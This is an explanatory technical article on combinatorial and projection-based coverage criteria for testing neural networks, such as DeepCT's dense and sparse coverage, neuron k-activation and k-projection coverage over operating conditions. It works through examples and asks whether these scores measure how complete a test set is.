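# Combinatorial and projection-based coverage criteria for neural networks, and whether they measure test completeness

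## What is combinatorial testing, and why apply it to neural networks?

Combinatorial testing is a method of checking software by trying every combination of a few inputs or settings at a time, because trying every combination of all of them would take too long. Since 2018 researchers have applied the method to neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The researchers count combinations of things inside a network, or in the situations where it has to work, and report the share that a set of tests has hit. That share is the test set's coverage, and a rule for computing it is a coverage criterion. Some papers use the term projection coverage, because looking at only two or three properties of a situation projects it onto those properties and ignores the rest.

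A developer runs ten thousand test images through a neural network, and nearly all the outputs are correct. Is that enough testing? In ordinary software, a coverage score partly answers that question, because of specific facts about how programs fail.

### Covering arrays

The smallest useful example has three on/off switches. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use it to introduce the arithmetic. Each switch is a factor, and on and off (1 and 0) are its values. Exhaustive testing needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tests. If testers only insist on seeing every pair of settings, four will do: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give the same four tests with real factors in place of the switches:

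| Test | Operating system | Processor | Network protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Windows | Intel | IPv4 |
| 011 | Windows | AMD | IPv6 |
| 101 | Linux | Intel | IPv6 |
| 110 | Linux | AMD | IPv4 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. A t-way combination is a choice of t factors and one value for each (papers on neural networks often write k for t). A cell is one combination of values for a given group of factors. The three pairs of factors here have four cells each, for a total of twelve. Each test hits one cell per pair, and the four tests hit all twelve cells with no repeats. A covering array is a list of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. Statisticians also use a stricter design, the orthogonal array, in which each combination appears equally often, but algorithms can compute covering arrays for much larger problems.

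The same four tests do worse on triples. The only group of three factors has eight cells, and the tests hit four of them, which is 50% coverage. None of the tests is 111, so a program that breaks only when all three switches are on will pass every test in the table.

For n factors with v values each, the number of cells is

$$\binom{n}{t}\,v^t,$$

and a single test hits $\binom{n}{t}$ of them at once, which is where the savings come from. No covering array can have fewer than $v^t$ tests, and good ones grow in proportion to $v^t \log n$. So extra factors are cheap and a larger t is expensive. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a magazine article that shares its title with the later handbook, put numbers on this: with 20 factors of five values each, their algorithm needed 444 tests for all triples and 3,019 for all four-way combinations, while going from 20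 factors to 30 raised the four-way figure only to 3,749. For ten on/off factors, 13 tests cover all triples, against 1,024 for exhaustive testing. Random tests get most of the way without any design, but the last few cells are costly. For ten factors with four values each, random generation took about 914 tests to hit every triple, where a covering array took 151.

### How many factors does a failure need?

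Combinatorial testing is of much use only if programs usually fail when just a few conditions hold together. The main evidence that they do comes from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They examined 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large distributed system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was building to collect and store scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. In their example, a microwave oven's control module fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, which counts as two conditions.

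A single condition triggered 68% of the NASA failures (67% in some of the group's other accounts). Another 25% required two conditions, 5% required three, and 2% required four. The 2010 handbook lists these results alongside data from other systems. Each figure below is the percentage of failures triggered by the given number of conditions or fewer.

| Conditions | NASA system | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | Network security | Collision avoidance (seeded faults) |
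|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 | 93 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 | | | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | | | 100 | 100 | | |

The factors in these studies were conditions that a person could describe in an error report, mostly input values and settings. In the web server, a file name above a certain length was enough to cause a failure by itself. Kuhn (2012) quotes a two-factor failure that occurred when an altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. The engineers had named such quantities before testing began, and could divide each into a few values or ranges.

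The NIST group drew what it calls the interaction rule from the table. The rule is that most failures need one or two factors, and progressively fewer need three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* claims that if no failure involves more than t factors, testing all t-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing. The same page puts the useful range at four-way to six-way combinations and adds that there is no guarantee of finding every defect. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security research centre, covers several newer data sets, including data from database systems, and still reports no failure that needed more than six variables.

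The curves all have the same general shape, but they rise at different rates. Testing only pairs of conditions would have missed 3% of the medical-device failures and 38% of those in the network security software. The medical-device figures also cover only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other records lacked enough detail to count conditions. Collecting more archives would not remove the selection bias, because archives contain only failures that someone encountered, and hardly anyone encounters a failure that requires eight conditions at once.

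The collision-avoidance column partly answers that last worry, because its faults were planted and did not depend on users finding them. Researchers at Siemens had put realistic faults in 41 versions of a module with 12 inputs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Kuhn and colleagues report that pairwise tests caught 53% of the faults and tests of up to five-way combinations caught all of them. The module was small and the faults were mostly single changes, such as a swapped constant or a dropped condition, so the result is weak evidence about undiscovered faults in large systems.

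Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their argument to software whose variables take a small set of discrete values, or continuous values that testers can sensibly divide into ranges, and whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. They also said that nobody can know in advance how many factors the worst failure in a given system will involve.

One possible reason that failures need so few factors, according to the 2010 handbook, is that programs branch on few variables. Faulty code does harm only when the program reaches it, and `if` and `while` statements determine which code the program reaches. Among 7,685 expressions from such statements in avionics software, 74% contained a single variable, 94% at most two and 98% at most three. These percentages are close to the NASA curve. If this explanation is right, the interaction rule partly reflects how people write code.

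### A neural network has no branches to cover

People do not write the decision rules of a neural network. A network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most popular activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron can therefore naturally be treated as on if its output is above zero and off otherwise.

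*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The three neurons of its first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) compute the sums $4x_1 + x_2$, $-2x_2$ and $-x_1 + x_2$. The input (0, 1) produces 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1, so the layer's activation pattern is on, off, on, or 101. The input (1, 0.5) produces 4.5, −1 and −0.5, so the pattern is 100. An activation pattern therefore has the same form as a test of three switches, but testers can set a switch directly, whereas they can control a neuron only through the network's input. Here the middle neuron's sum is never positive, so no valid input can turn it on.

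A training procedure, rather than a developer, adjusts the weights until the network gives mostly right answers on the training data, a large set of examples with known answers. The developers then measure accuracy on test data, which are examples kept out of training. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used throughout this literature, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object that accuracy is informative only to the extent that the test data are representative, and that it doesn't show what happened inside the network. They wanted something like the coverage criteria used for ordinary software.

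Those criteria count pieces of code. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes of its `if` statements that they reach. One European space standard requires 100% statement coverage for its critical software. A neural network meets such a requirement very easily, because the code of a typical image classifier is a fixed series of multiplications and additions that runs in much the same way whether the picture shows a cat or a lorry. The network tells the two apart through its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that in most of the networks they tried, one random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

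ReLU is the closest thing a neural network has to a branch, since it passes on either its input or zero. Unlike a branch in a program, it has no condition that a programmer wrote for a purpose, and it does not send the computation down one path instead of another. The other neurons still contribute to the same output, and Pei and colleagues note that a neuron's influence on later neurons fades gradually as its output falls.

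### From single neurons to combinations

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons instead of statements. Their neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. With $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the test set and $\tau$ for a threshold (often zero),

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x)>\tau \text{ for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

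The paper's formula uses a "for all" sign where its prose definition requires "at least one". In the paper's illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons in a small network, so the neuron coverage is 62.5%.

In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues refined the on/off count. They recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divided that range into equal sections, and measured the share of sections that the tests hit. They treated outputs outside the range as a separate corner-case region, which tests drawn from ordinary data rarely enter.

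Both measures treat each neuron separately, which makes neuron coverage in particular easy to satisfy. If one input turns on all three neurons in a layer, neuron coverage of that layer is already 100%. But the input has covered only three of the twelve cells for pairs of neurons, or 25%, and it doesn't show what the network does when one neuron is on and another is off. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, report a criticism from the literature that neuron coverage can be too coarse, because testers can easily find a test set that achieves full coverage of a network that trivial adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer) still fool.

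DeepXplore itself contains a good example of what the single-neuron view leaves out. Suppose that one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and that the network takes any picture which strongly activates both for a car. It will then misclassify a clown. A test set with ordinary faces and red cars activates each of the two neurons, and neuron coverage counts both as done, though no test has ever activated them together. (Real neurons seldom have such tidy meanings, as Pei and colleagues say themselves.)

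Testing every activation pattern of a layer would take too long. A layer of 64 neurons has $2^{64}$ on/off patterns, about 18 billion billion, but only 2,016 pairs of neurons, which have 8,064 on/off combinations in total. Covering arrays were designed to test these smaller combinations instead of every full pattern. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to neural networks and introduces DeepCT, a tool that counts on/off combinations of small groups of neurons within a layer. The work was motivated partly by the finding that most software faults involve only a few parameters. That finding is a reason to try the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea works, because Kuhn's factors were named inputs and settings, and the NASA reports contain no evidence on whether a network's failures depend on a few neurons.

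Neuron states are also only one possible kind of factor. Some researchers have counted combinations of operating conditions, which are labelled properties of the network's surroundings, such as weather, lighting or road type. These are much closer to the factors in the software studies, because a person names them in advance and can list their values. Other researchers count combinations of learned features. A generative model compresses each image into a small set of numbers, which is a point in the model's latent space, and can produce a new image from any such set. Dividing the range of each number into intervals turns it into a factor with a few values that nobody had to label.

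### What a full score could mean

Whichever factors one picks, the result is a percentage, which people take as a measure of either test adequacy or test completeness. Adequacy means that a test set meets a stated criterion. Counting is enough to show, for example, that the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 are adequate for pairs. Completeness is a stronger claim, which means that passing the tests justifies the belief that they have missed no important kind of failure. For the three switches, completeness depends on whether any failure needs all three at once, which counting pairs cannot show. That requires outside evidence, and for ordinary software the failure data above provide some of it.

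The literature on neural networks moves rather freely between these readings. Marijan and Gotlieb write that testers use coverage metrics to assess the completeness of a test set. Huang and colleagues call it an intuition that high coverage means a lower chance of undetected bugs, which seems about right for 2018. The link was not much better established by 2025, when *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues) surveyed 89 papers and still listed the correlation between structural coverage and the objectives of testing as an open challenge.

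Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count as a failure. For ordinary programs, the NIST handbook distinguishes a fault, which is a difference between the program and a correct one, from a failure, which is a wrong result. One fault can cause many failures. In a neural network, a failure is a misprediction, meaning a wrong output for one input. DeepXplore found that a network that steers a car correctly turned left on one photograph of a bend, but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. If darker copies of 500 other bends had the same effect, there would be 501 mispredictions but quite possibly only one fault, such as a lack of dim scenes in the training data.

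A neural network has no correct version to compare against and no faulty line of code to identify, and Marijan and Gotlieb observe that the fault may be in the training data rather than in any code. Studies that try to count faults therefore usually approximate them by clustering similar mispredictions. Many others just count mispredictions, although Pei and colleagues warned in 2017 that searching only for wrong behaviours may keep turning up the same root cause. Thousands of wrong answers from a test set can therefore all come from a single fault.

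## How is coverage defined over combinations of neurons?

In DeepCT, Ma and colleagues count a neuron as on if its output is above zero and off otherwise. A group of t neurons in a layer has $2^t$ possible combinations of on/off states, which they call neuron-activation configurations. A test set covers a configuration if at least one input puts all t neurons in the required states.

Each group contains neurons from only one layer. *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2019), the conference version of the same work, gives two reasons. First, neurons in a layer aren't connected to each other, but the neurons in the next layer add up their outputs, so the next layer's behavior depends on their combined state. Second, different layers respond to different kinds of pattern, from edges and corners in early layers to parts of objects in later ones.

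### Dense coverage, sparse coverage and "completeness"

Ma and colleagues illustrate their criteria with four neurons and four test inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four neurons form six pairs with four cells each, for a total of 24 cells. Neurons 1 and 3 are in the same state in every row, and so are neurons 2 and 4, so the tests hit only 00 and 11 for these two pairs. The tests hit all four cells for each of the other four pairs, so they cover 20 of the 24 cells.

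Write $\Theta$ for the set of all groups of t neurons in the layer, and $h(\theta)$ for the number of cells of a group $\theta$ that the tests hit. Then

$$\text{dense coverage}=\frac{\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}h(\theta)}{2^t\,|\Theta|},\qquad \text{sparse coverage}=\frac{|\{\theta\in\Theta : h(\theta)=2^t\}|}{|\Theta|}.$$

Dense coverage is the share of cells the tests hit, here 20/24, or 83.3%. Sparse coverage is the share of groups in which the tests hit every cell, here 4/6, or 66.7%.

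The last criterion, (p,t)-completeness, is the share of groups of t neurons for which the tests hit at least a fraction p of the cells. In the example, the tests hit at least two of the four cells for each of the six pairs, so (0.5,2)-completeness is 100%. With p = 1, the criterion is the same as sparse coverage, which is 66.7% in the example.

The 2018 preprint defines (p,t)-completeness as a probability and the 2019 paper defines it as a proportion, but both use the same worked example, which computes a proportion of neuron groups. The name is unfortunate because the measure does not show whether the tests have missed an important kind of failure. A test set can score 100% on (0.5,2)-completeness and still miss half of all the pair cells. The four inputs above do much worse on triples than on pairs. Every group of three neurons contains one of the two matching pairs, so the inputs hit only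 four of each group's eight cells, for a dense coverage of 50% and a sparse coverage of zero.

For pairs, dense coverage is the average of (p,2)-completeness at p = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A pair with three cells hit counts towards three of those four figures, so it contributes three quarters to the average. A table listing all five scores therefore contains less independent information than it seems to.

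### A single input already scores 25%

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed almost the same measure as part of a set of metrics for automated driving. The user picks a layer with c neurons and a group size k. A program then makes a table of every on/off combination for every group of k neurons, runs the data through the network, and ticks off the cells that occur. The neuron k-activation metric is

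$$\frac{\text{number of cells hit}}{\binom{c}{k}\,2^k}.$$

The layer has $\binom{c}{k}$ groups of k neurons, so the denominator is the same as that of dense coverage, $2^t|\Theta|$, with $t = k$. The numerators are also the same count, so the two measures are identical for a single layer. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) later calls the k-neuron measure neuron k-projection coverage.

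Cheng and colleagues give a different argument for measuring combinations of neurons. They take an active ReLU neuron as a sign that the network has detected some feature, and expect features near the output to be high-level. They therefore recommend layers close to the output, where a combination of active neurons would describe a kind of scenario without anyone having to label it. They also say that the metric reflects completeness, meaning that the training data may have covered all important scenarios. Their short paper offers no experiment to support this claim, which is much bigger than DeepCT's claim about the share of neuron groups.

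They add that for k = 1 the metric includes ordinary neuron coverage of the layer. This is nearly right, but the metric also counts off states, so a neuron that is on for every test is fully covered under neuron coverage but only half covered under this metric.

The off states have an important consequence for reading the scores. For any one input, each neuron is either on or off, so each group of k neurons is in exactly one of its $2^k$ cells. One input therefore hits $\binom{c}{k}$ cells, and its score is

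$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{c}{k}\,2^k}=\frac{1}{2^k}.$$

That is 25% for pairs and 12.5% for triples, whatever the network and whatever the input. A photograph of a road, a blank image and random noise all score the same on their own. No non-empty test set can score less than this, because adding tests never removes a cell. A score of 30% for pairs sounds like almost a third of the work, but it is only 5 points above the minimum, with 70 points to go. One can correct for this by rescaling a dense score D to

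$$\frac{D-2^{-k}}{1-2^{-k}},$$

which is zero for a single input and one for full coverage. I know of no reason not to report it, but the papers give raw scores.

In DeepCT, Ma and colleagues report that 10,000 random variations on an MNIST digit reached 34.95% dense coverage of pairs in a network with three hidden layers. The correction lowers this to 13.3%. Sparse coverage needs no correction because it starts at zero, since a test set needs at least four inputs to fully cover even one pair. The same tests reached 2.28% sparse coverage.

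### How the number of cells grows

The table gives the number of cells in a single layer, from the formula $\binom{c}{k}2^k$.

| Neurons in the layer | Cells for pairs | Cells for triples |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,064 | 333,312 |
| 256 | 130,560 | 22.1 million |
| 512 | 523,264 | 178 million |
| 2,048 | 8,384,512 | 11.4 billion |
| 4,096 | 33.5 million | 92 billion |

Doubling the width of a layer multiplies the pair cells by about four and the triple cells by about eight.

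Some recent work has left the criterion out because of the computation it requires. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared coverage criteria on transformer language models but excluded DeepCT's, classing its complexity as exponential. The complexity is exponential in t, but for a fixed t it grows only as a power of the layer's width. The paper's memory estimate also multiplies the number of cells by the number of tests, but computing the score requires only one bit per cell. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is about 4 megabytes for pairs and 11 gigabytes for triples. Each test would still have to go through 8.4 million pairs in every such layer, which is a lot of computation in a large model. Pairs seem demanding but feasible, and triples are probably impractical for most purposes.

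### What counts as a neuron, and when is it on?

The definitions leave several choices to the tester, and these choices can change the score without any change to the tests.

The most obvious group of neurons to combine is a layer. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses the toy network from the previous section and gives weights for a second hidden layer, also with three neurons. The input (0, 1) produces the pattern 101 in both layers. The input (1, 0.5) produces 100 in the first layer and 110 in the second. Together, the inputs cover five of the twelve pair cells in the first layer (41.7%) and six of the twelve in the second (50%).

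Testers can also pool several layers by forming groups within each layer and computing one score over all the groups, as Ma and colleagues do. The score then depends mostly on wide layers, which contribute a disproportionate share of the groups. In Ma and colleagues' network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, the middle layer has 20% of the neurons but only 11% of the pairs.

Dense coverage also depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as on. In the second layer of the toy network, the input (0, 1) gives outputs of 3, 0 and 8 after ReLU, and (1, 0.5) gives 9, 13.5 and 0. With the threshold at zero, dense coverage is 50%. At 10, only the middle neuron is ever on, and coverage falls to 41.7%. At 14, no neuron is ever on, and the two inputs together cover 25%, the same as either alone. Lowering the threshold never reduces ordinary neuron coverage, but it can raise or lower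 dense coverage, because a very low threshold leaves every neuron on and a very high one leaves every neuron off.

Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU, but not for every activation function. The sigmoid function always has a positive output, so with a threshold of zero every neuron would always be on and any test set would score 25% for pairs. Guo and colleagues mention 0.5 and 0.75 as thresholds for neuron coverage. *FakeSpotter* (2019), which describes a method for detecting AI-generated faces from neuron activity, sets each layer's threshold to the layer's average output on training data. This at least accounts for differences in scale between layers.

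Image networks also require a decision about what counts as one neuron. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records each filter's response at every position. The grid of responses from one filter is called a channel. Sahu and colleagues analysed a convolutional layer in a network that monitors road tunnels. The layer had 255 channels of 32 by 52 positions, or 424,320 outputs. Treating each output as a neuron would give about 360 billion pair cells. They instead averaged each channel to a single number, which left 255 values and 129,540 cells.

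Forty images scored 25.39% on this layer and 509 images scored 25.58%, barely above the 25% minimum. A single input hits 32,385 cells, and the 40 images hit 32,893, which is 508 more. Each averaged value that changes state adds about one new cell with each of the other 254, so exactly two of the 255 values changed state across the 40 images. The same arithmetic gives three for the 509 images. The images may still have differed, since a filter can respond at different places in two images and have an average on the same side of zero for both.

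Guo and colleagues describe an alternative to averaging called filter coverage, which counts a channel as on if more than half of its outputs are positive. Suppose that a filter followed by ReLU has positive outputs at 10 of 1,664 positions. Filter coverage counts the channel as off, but averaging with a threshold of zero counts it as on because the average is above zero. Small objects would often produce this kind of response.

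Ren and colleagues had to define neurons anew for transformers. They count the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules, along with some intermediate values, but exclude the query, key and value vectors used to compute attention. Other definitions would be defensible. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless it is reported with the layer, the threshold and the definition of a neuron.

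### Combinations across two layers

DeepCT ignores how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. Sun and colleagues had earlier based their criteria on these effects, adapting a rule from avionics software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the criterion closest to MC/DC, two inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if the earlier neuron switches state, all the other neurons in its layer keep theirs, and the later neuron also switches.

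Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, tried to combine this idea with DeepCT's. Their criterion requires two-way coverage of each triplet of neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. A triplet contains three pairs, so it has twelve cells to cover. They argue that the pair within a layer captures interactions between neurons, while the pairs across layers capture the effect of a condition on an outcome. The second claim is weak because the criterion doesn't require the rest of the layer to stay fixed, so a test set can cover a pair across layers even if the earlier neuron has no influence on the later one.

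They tried the criterion on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, a family of small image classifiers, using MNIST digits. These are the averages over the three networks:

| Test inputs | Triplet coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random | 8.9% | 30.5% |
| 550 guided | 31% | 98.5% |

Sekhon and Fleming's ten inputs score only 8.9% because they define two-way coverage as the proportion of pairs for which the tests have hit every combination of values, which is sparse coverage. If they had counted individual combinations of values, the score would have been at least 25%, which one input is enough to reach, or at least 12.5% if they had counted the joint states of all three neurons. Their 8.9% is therefore not comparable with a dense score from DeepCT or from Cheng and colleagues, and it isn't evidence that Sekhon and Fleming's criterion is harder to satisfy than those.

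LeNet-5 has 651,720 triplets, and updating its coverage took 2.08 seconds on average. That total matches a network with successive layers of 6, 6, 16, 16, 120, 84, 10 and 10 neurons, counting each convolution channel as one neuron. If the triplets were counted this way, 92% of them span the layers of 120 and 84 neurons, so the score for the whole network mostly reflects coverage of those two layers.

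The guided inputs came from a search that picks an unfinished triplet and changes the brightness of an image to push the three neurons towards a missing combination. The search is also designed to make the three networks disagree about the image, which counts as a failure. Of the 550 inputs, 483 (87.8%) were failures. Sekhon and Fleming compare this with less than 10% for DeepCT, but the comparison is unfair because their search directly targeted disagreements. They also started from all images, including any on which the networks already disagreed, and they acknowledge that this way of recognising failures flags some correct outputs as wrong.

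The coverage figures also don't show that guidance helped. The guided set had 550 inputs and the random set had ten, and Sekhon and Fleming report no score for 550 random inputs. Their neuron coverage figures are odd too. They say that most inputs activate all the neurons of LeNet-1, and that two inputs are enough for 100% neuron coverage. But if ten random inputs had fully covered LeNet-1, the average over the three networks would have been at least 33.3%, and they report 30.5%.

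LeNet-1's triplet coverage reached only about 11.6% after 550 inputs, which Sekhon and Fleming attribute to its neurons being nearly always on. Such a network looks thoroughly tested under neuron coverage, but its combination coverage is low because hardly any off states have occurred. Low coverage does not show whether any input could produce the missing states, and this matters for any criterion that counts combinations.

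### Importance-driven coverage

All of these criteria reduce a neuron's output to on or off, which discards how strongly it responds. Guo and colleagues describe one alternative, NeuraL Coverage, which measures how much the outputs in a layer vary and how they vary together. It has no upper limit, so no test set can reach full coverage. Importance-driven coverage is still expressed as a percentage and keeps some information about response strength, but it applies to only a few neurons.

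Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, start by looking for the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. They use a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It begins with the network's output value for an input and shares that value out backwards, one layer at a time. For a neuron j with output $a_j$, connected by weights $w_{jk}$ to neurons k in the next layer, the relevance is

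$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_{i}a_i\,w_{ik}+\epsilon}\,R_k,$$

where i runs over all the neurons in j's own layer and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron in the next layer has a relevance of 10, and two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Gerasimou and colleagues add up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keep the top m neurons of a chosen layer, normally the last one before the output. In their experiments m was between 6 and 12.

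Next, they use the k-means algorithm to group each important neuron's outputs on the training data into clusters of similar values. They choose the number of clusters for each neuron using a silhouette score, which is high when values lie close to others in their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. For example, a neuron whose output is usually near zero or near five would get two clusters.

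A cell is now one choice of cluster for every important neuron. If neuron n has $c_n$ clusters, then

$$\text{importance-driven coverage}=\frac{\text{number of cluster combinations hit}}{\prod_{n=1}^{m}c_n}.$$

For each test input, the method assigns every important neuron's output to the cluster with the nearest centre, so each input covers exactly one combination of clusters. Six neurons with two clusters each have 64 combinations, so one input covers 1.6% of them, while twelve such neurons have 4,096 combinations.

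Importance-driven coverage is quite different from pairwise coverage, even though both count combinations. DeepCT covers every neuron in a layer but combines only a few at a time, so a single input hits a cell in every group. Importance-driven coverage requires all combinations of clusters across a very small set of neurons. Each input hits only one of these combinations, so a test set can never hit more cells than it has inputs. If twelve neurons had three clusters each, there would be 531,441 combinations, and the 10,000 MNIST test images could not score above 1.9%. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about $1.9\times10^{25}$ combinations. Gerasimou and colleagues find that the score falls as m rises. The tester chooses m, and scores for different values of m are not comparable.

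To check whether the method picks the right neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the most relevant pixels of each test image and measured how far the outputs of the selected neurons moved, compared with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In LeNet-5, the average distance was 4.18 for the selected neurons and 0.93 for the random ones, and the difference was in the same direction in the other networks they tried. This is some support for the method, but the test is partly circular because they used relevance propagation to choose both the neurons and the pixels. Neurons with large outputs also tend to receive more relevance, and large outputs can change by more.

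Choosing neurons by their total relevance over the training data also favours neurons that matter in common situations, because those situations contribute most to the total. A neuron that matters only in a rare situation may not make the top twelve, and no combination that involves it would then count towards the score.

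## How is coverage defined over projections of the operating conditions?

A tester who learns that two neurons have never been on together may have no idea what photograph to take next. A tester who learns that the data contain no wet roads at night knows exactly. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, count combinations of operating conditions such as weather and road type. They argue that criteria based on a network's internal structure are less likely to bring direct benefits, because nobody can enforce what an individual neuron means. (All three nevertheless helped to propose the neuron k-activation metric later the same year.)

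Engineers who build automated vehicles already write such conditions down as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system should work, including weather, time of day, geography and traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so the tests should at least cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Projection coverage is one way to measure how far a set of tests meets that requirement.

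### Six photographs of a motorway

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, describe an open-source toolbox of that name for engineers who have to argue that a neural network is safe. Their example uses five categories of operating condition:

| Category | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | cloudy, rainy, sunny |
| Time | day, night |
| Lane | inner, outer |
| Curvature | straight, left-bending, right-bending |
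| Surface | dry, wet |

A scenario is one value from each category, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenarios. The example's six photographs of the A9 motorway near Munich each show a different scenario, so they cover 6 of the 72, or 8.3%.

Projecting a scenario onto two categories means keeping its values for those two and dropping the other three. A photograph taken from the outer lane of a straight, wet road on a rainy night becomes "rainy, night" for one pair of categories and "outer, wet" for another. Weather and time have 3 × 2 = 6 possible combinations, or cells, weather and curvature have 3 × 3 = 9, and all ten pairs of categories together have 57. One photograph covers ten cells, one per pair, or 17.5%. The six photographs together cover 32, or 56.1%.

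All six photographs show the same place, so the road's curvature is presumably the same in each. If so, photographs from that spot could cover at most 39 of the 57 cells (68.4%), because the other 18 involve one of the two missing curvatures. The toolbox uses an integer program to find the scene that would add the most cells. Here that scene is a dry, right-bending road on a cloudy night, seen from the inner lane. It would add seven cells, so a single photograph taken elsewhere would also bring the total to 39.

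Nine well-chosen scenes are enough to cover all 57 pair cells. Eight are too few, because weather and curvature alone have nine combinations. But any set that covers all 57 must include a scene on a sunny night.

### Weights and impossible scenes

The full definition from Cheng and colleagues deals with such scenes, and also lets the user ask for more than one data point per cell. It has four steps:

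1. Experts choose n categories, each with a short list of values. Every data point then has one value per category.
2. They give each value a weight, which is a whole number. The weights of the values in a cell, normally multiplied together, fix how many data points the cell needs.
3. They write down constraints, which are rules that every possible scene obeys.
4. A program projects the data onto every group of k categories and counts the data points in each cell.

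Write $n_c$ for the number of data points in cell $c$, and $w_c$ for the number it needs. The sums below run over the feasible cells of every group of k categories. In simplified notation,

$$\text{k-projection coverage}=\frac{\sum_{c}\min(n_c,\,w_c)}{\sum_{c}w_c}.$$

The minimum in the numerator stops a crowded cell from making up for an empty one. If a cell needs four data points and has fifty, it contributes four. When every weight is one, the score is the share of feasible cells that contain at least one data point. If each category also has only two values and there are no constraints, the formula is the same as the one for dense coverage of a layer of neurons.

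Suppose that the motorway engineers give rain a weight of 3, night a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. The cell for a rainy night then needs six photographs, a rainy day needs three and a sunny day needs one. The denominator for pairs grows from 57 to 87. (The definition also allows adding the weights or taking the larger one, in which case a rainy night needs five photographs or three.)

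Weights can change a score considerably. In an example from the paper, three scenarios contain three, two and one data points. There are three categories with three values each, and no two scenarios share a value. With weights of one, the data cover 9 of 27 pair cells, or 33.3%. With a weight of two for every value, each pair cell needs four data points, and the score falls to 18/108, or 16.7%.

Weights are assigned to single values, so an engineer can't raise the requirement for rainy nights alone. Raising the weight of rain also raises the requirement for other combinations that include it, such as rain in the inner lane or rain on a left-hand bend. Each data point also counts equally, so six consecutive frames from one second of video would satisfy a requirement for six rainy-night images, although they show almost the same thing.

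Constraints remove impossible cells from the denominator. If sunny nights are impossible, the motorway example has 60 scenarios instead of 72, and 56 pair cells instead of 57. The 32 cells that the photographs hit then give 57.1% coverage instead of 56.1%. Another example from Cheng and colleagues includes the number of lanes and the lane in which the car is driving. One of its 70 pair cells has the car in the second lane of a one-lane road. Without a constraint that excludes this cell, no data set could score above 69/70.

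A set of rules can also make a cell impossible even if no single rule excludes it. Suppose roadworks close the inner lane at night and the outer lane whenever the road is wet. Then no photograph can be taken from either lane when the road is wet at night. A program therefore has to consider the rules together to find the right denominator.

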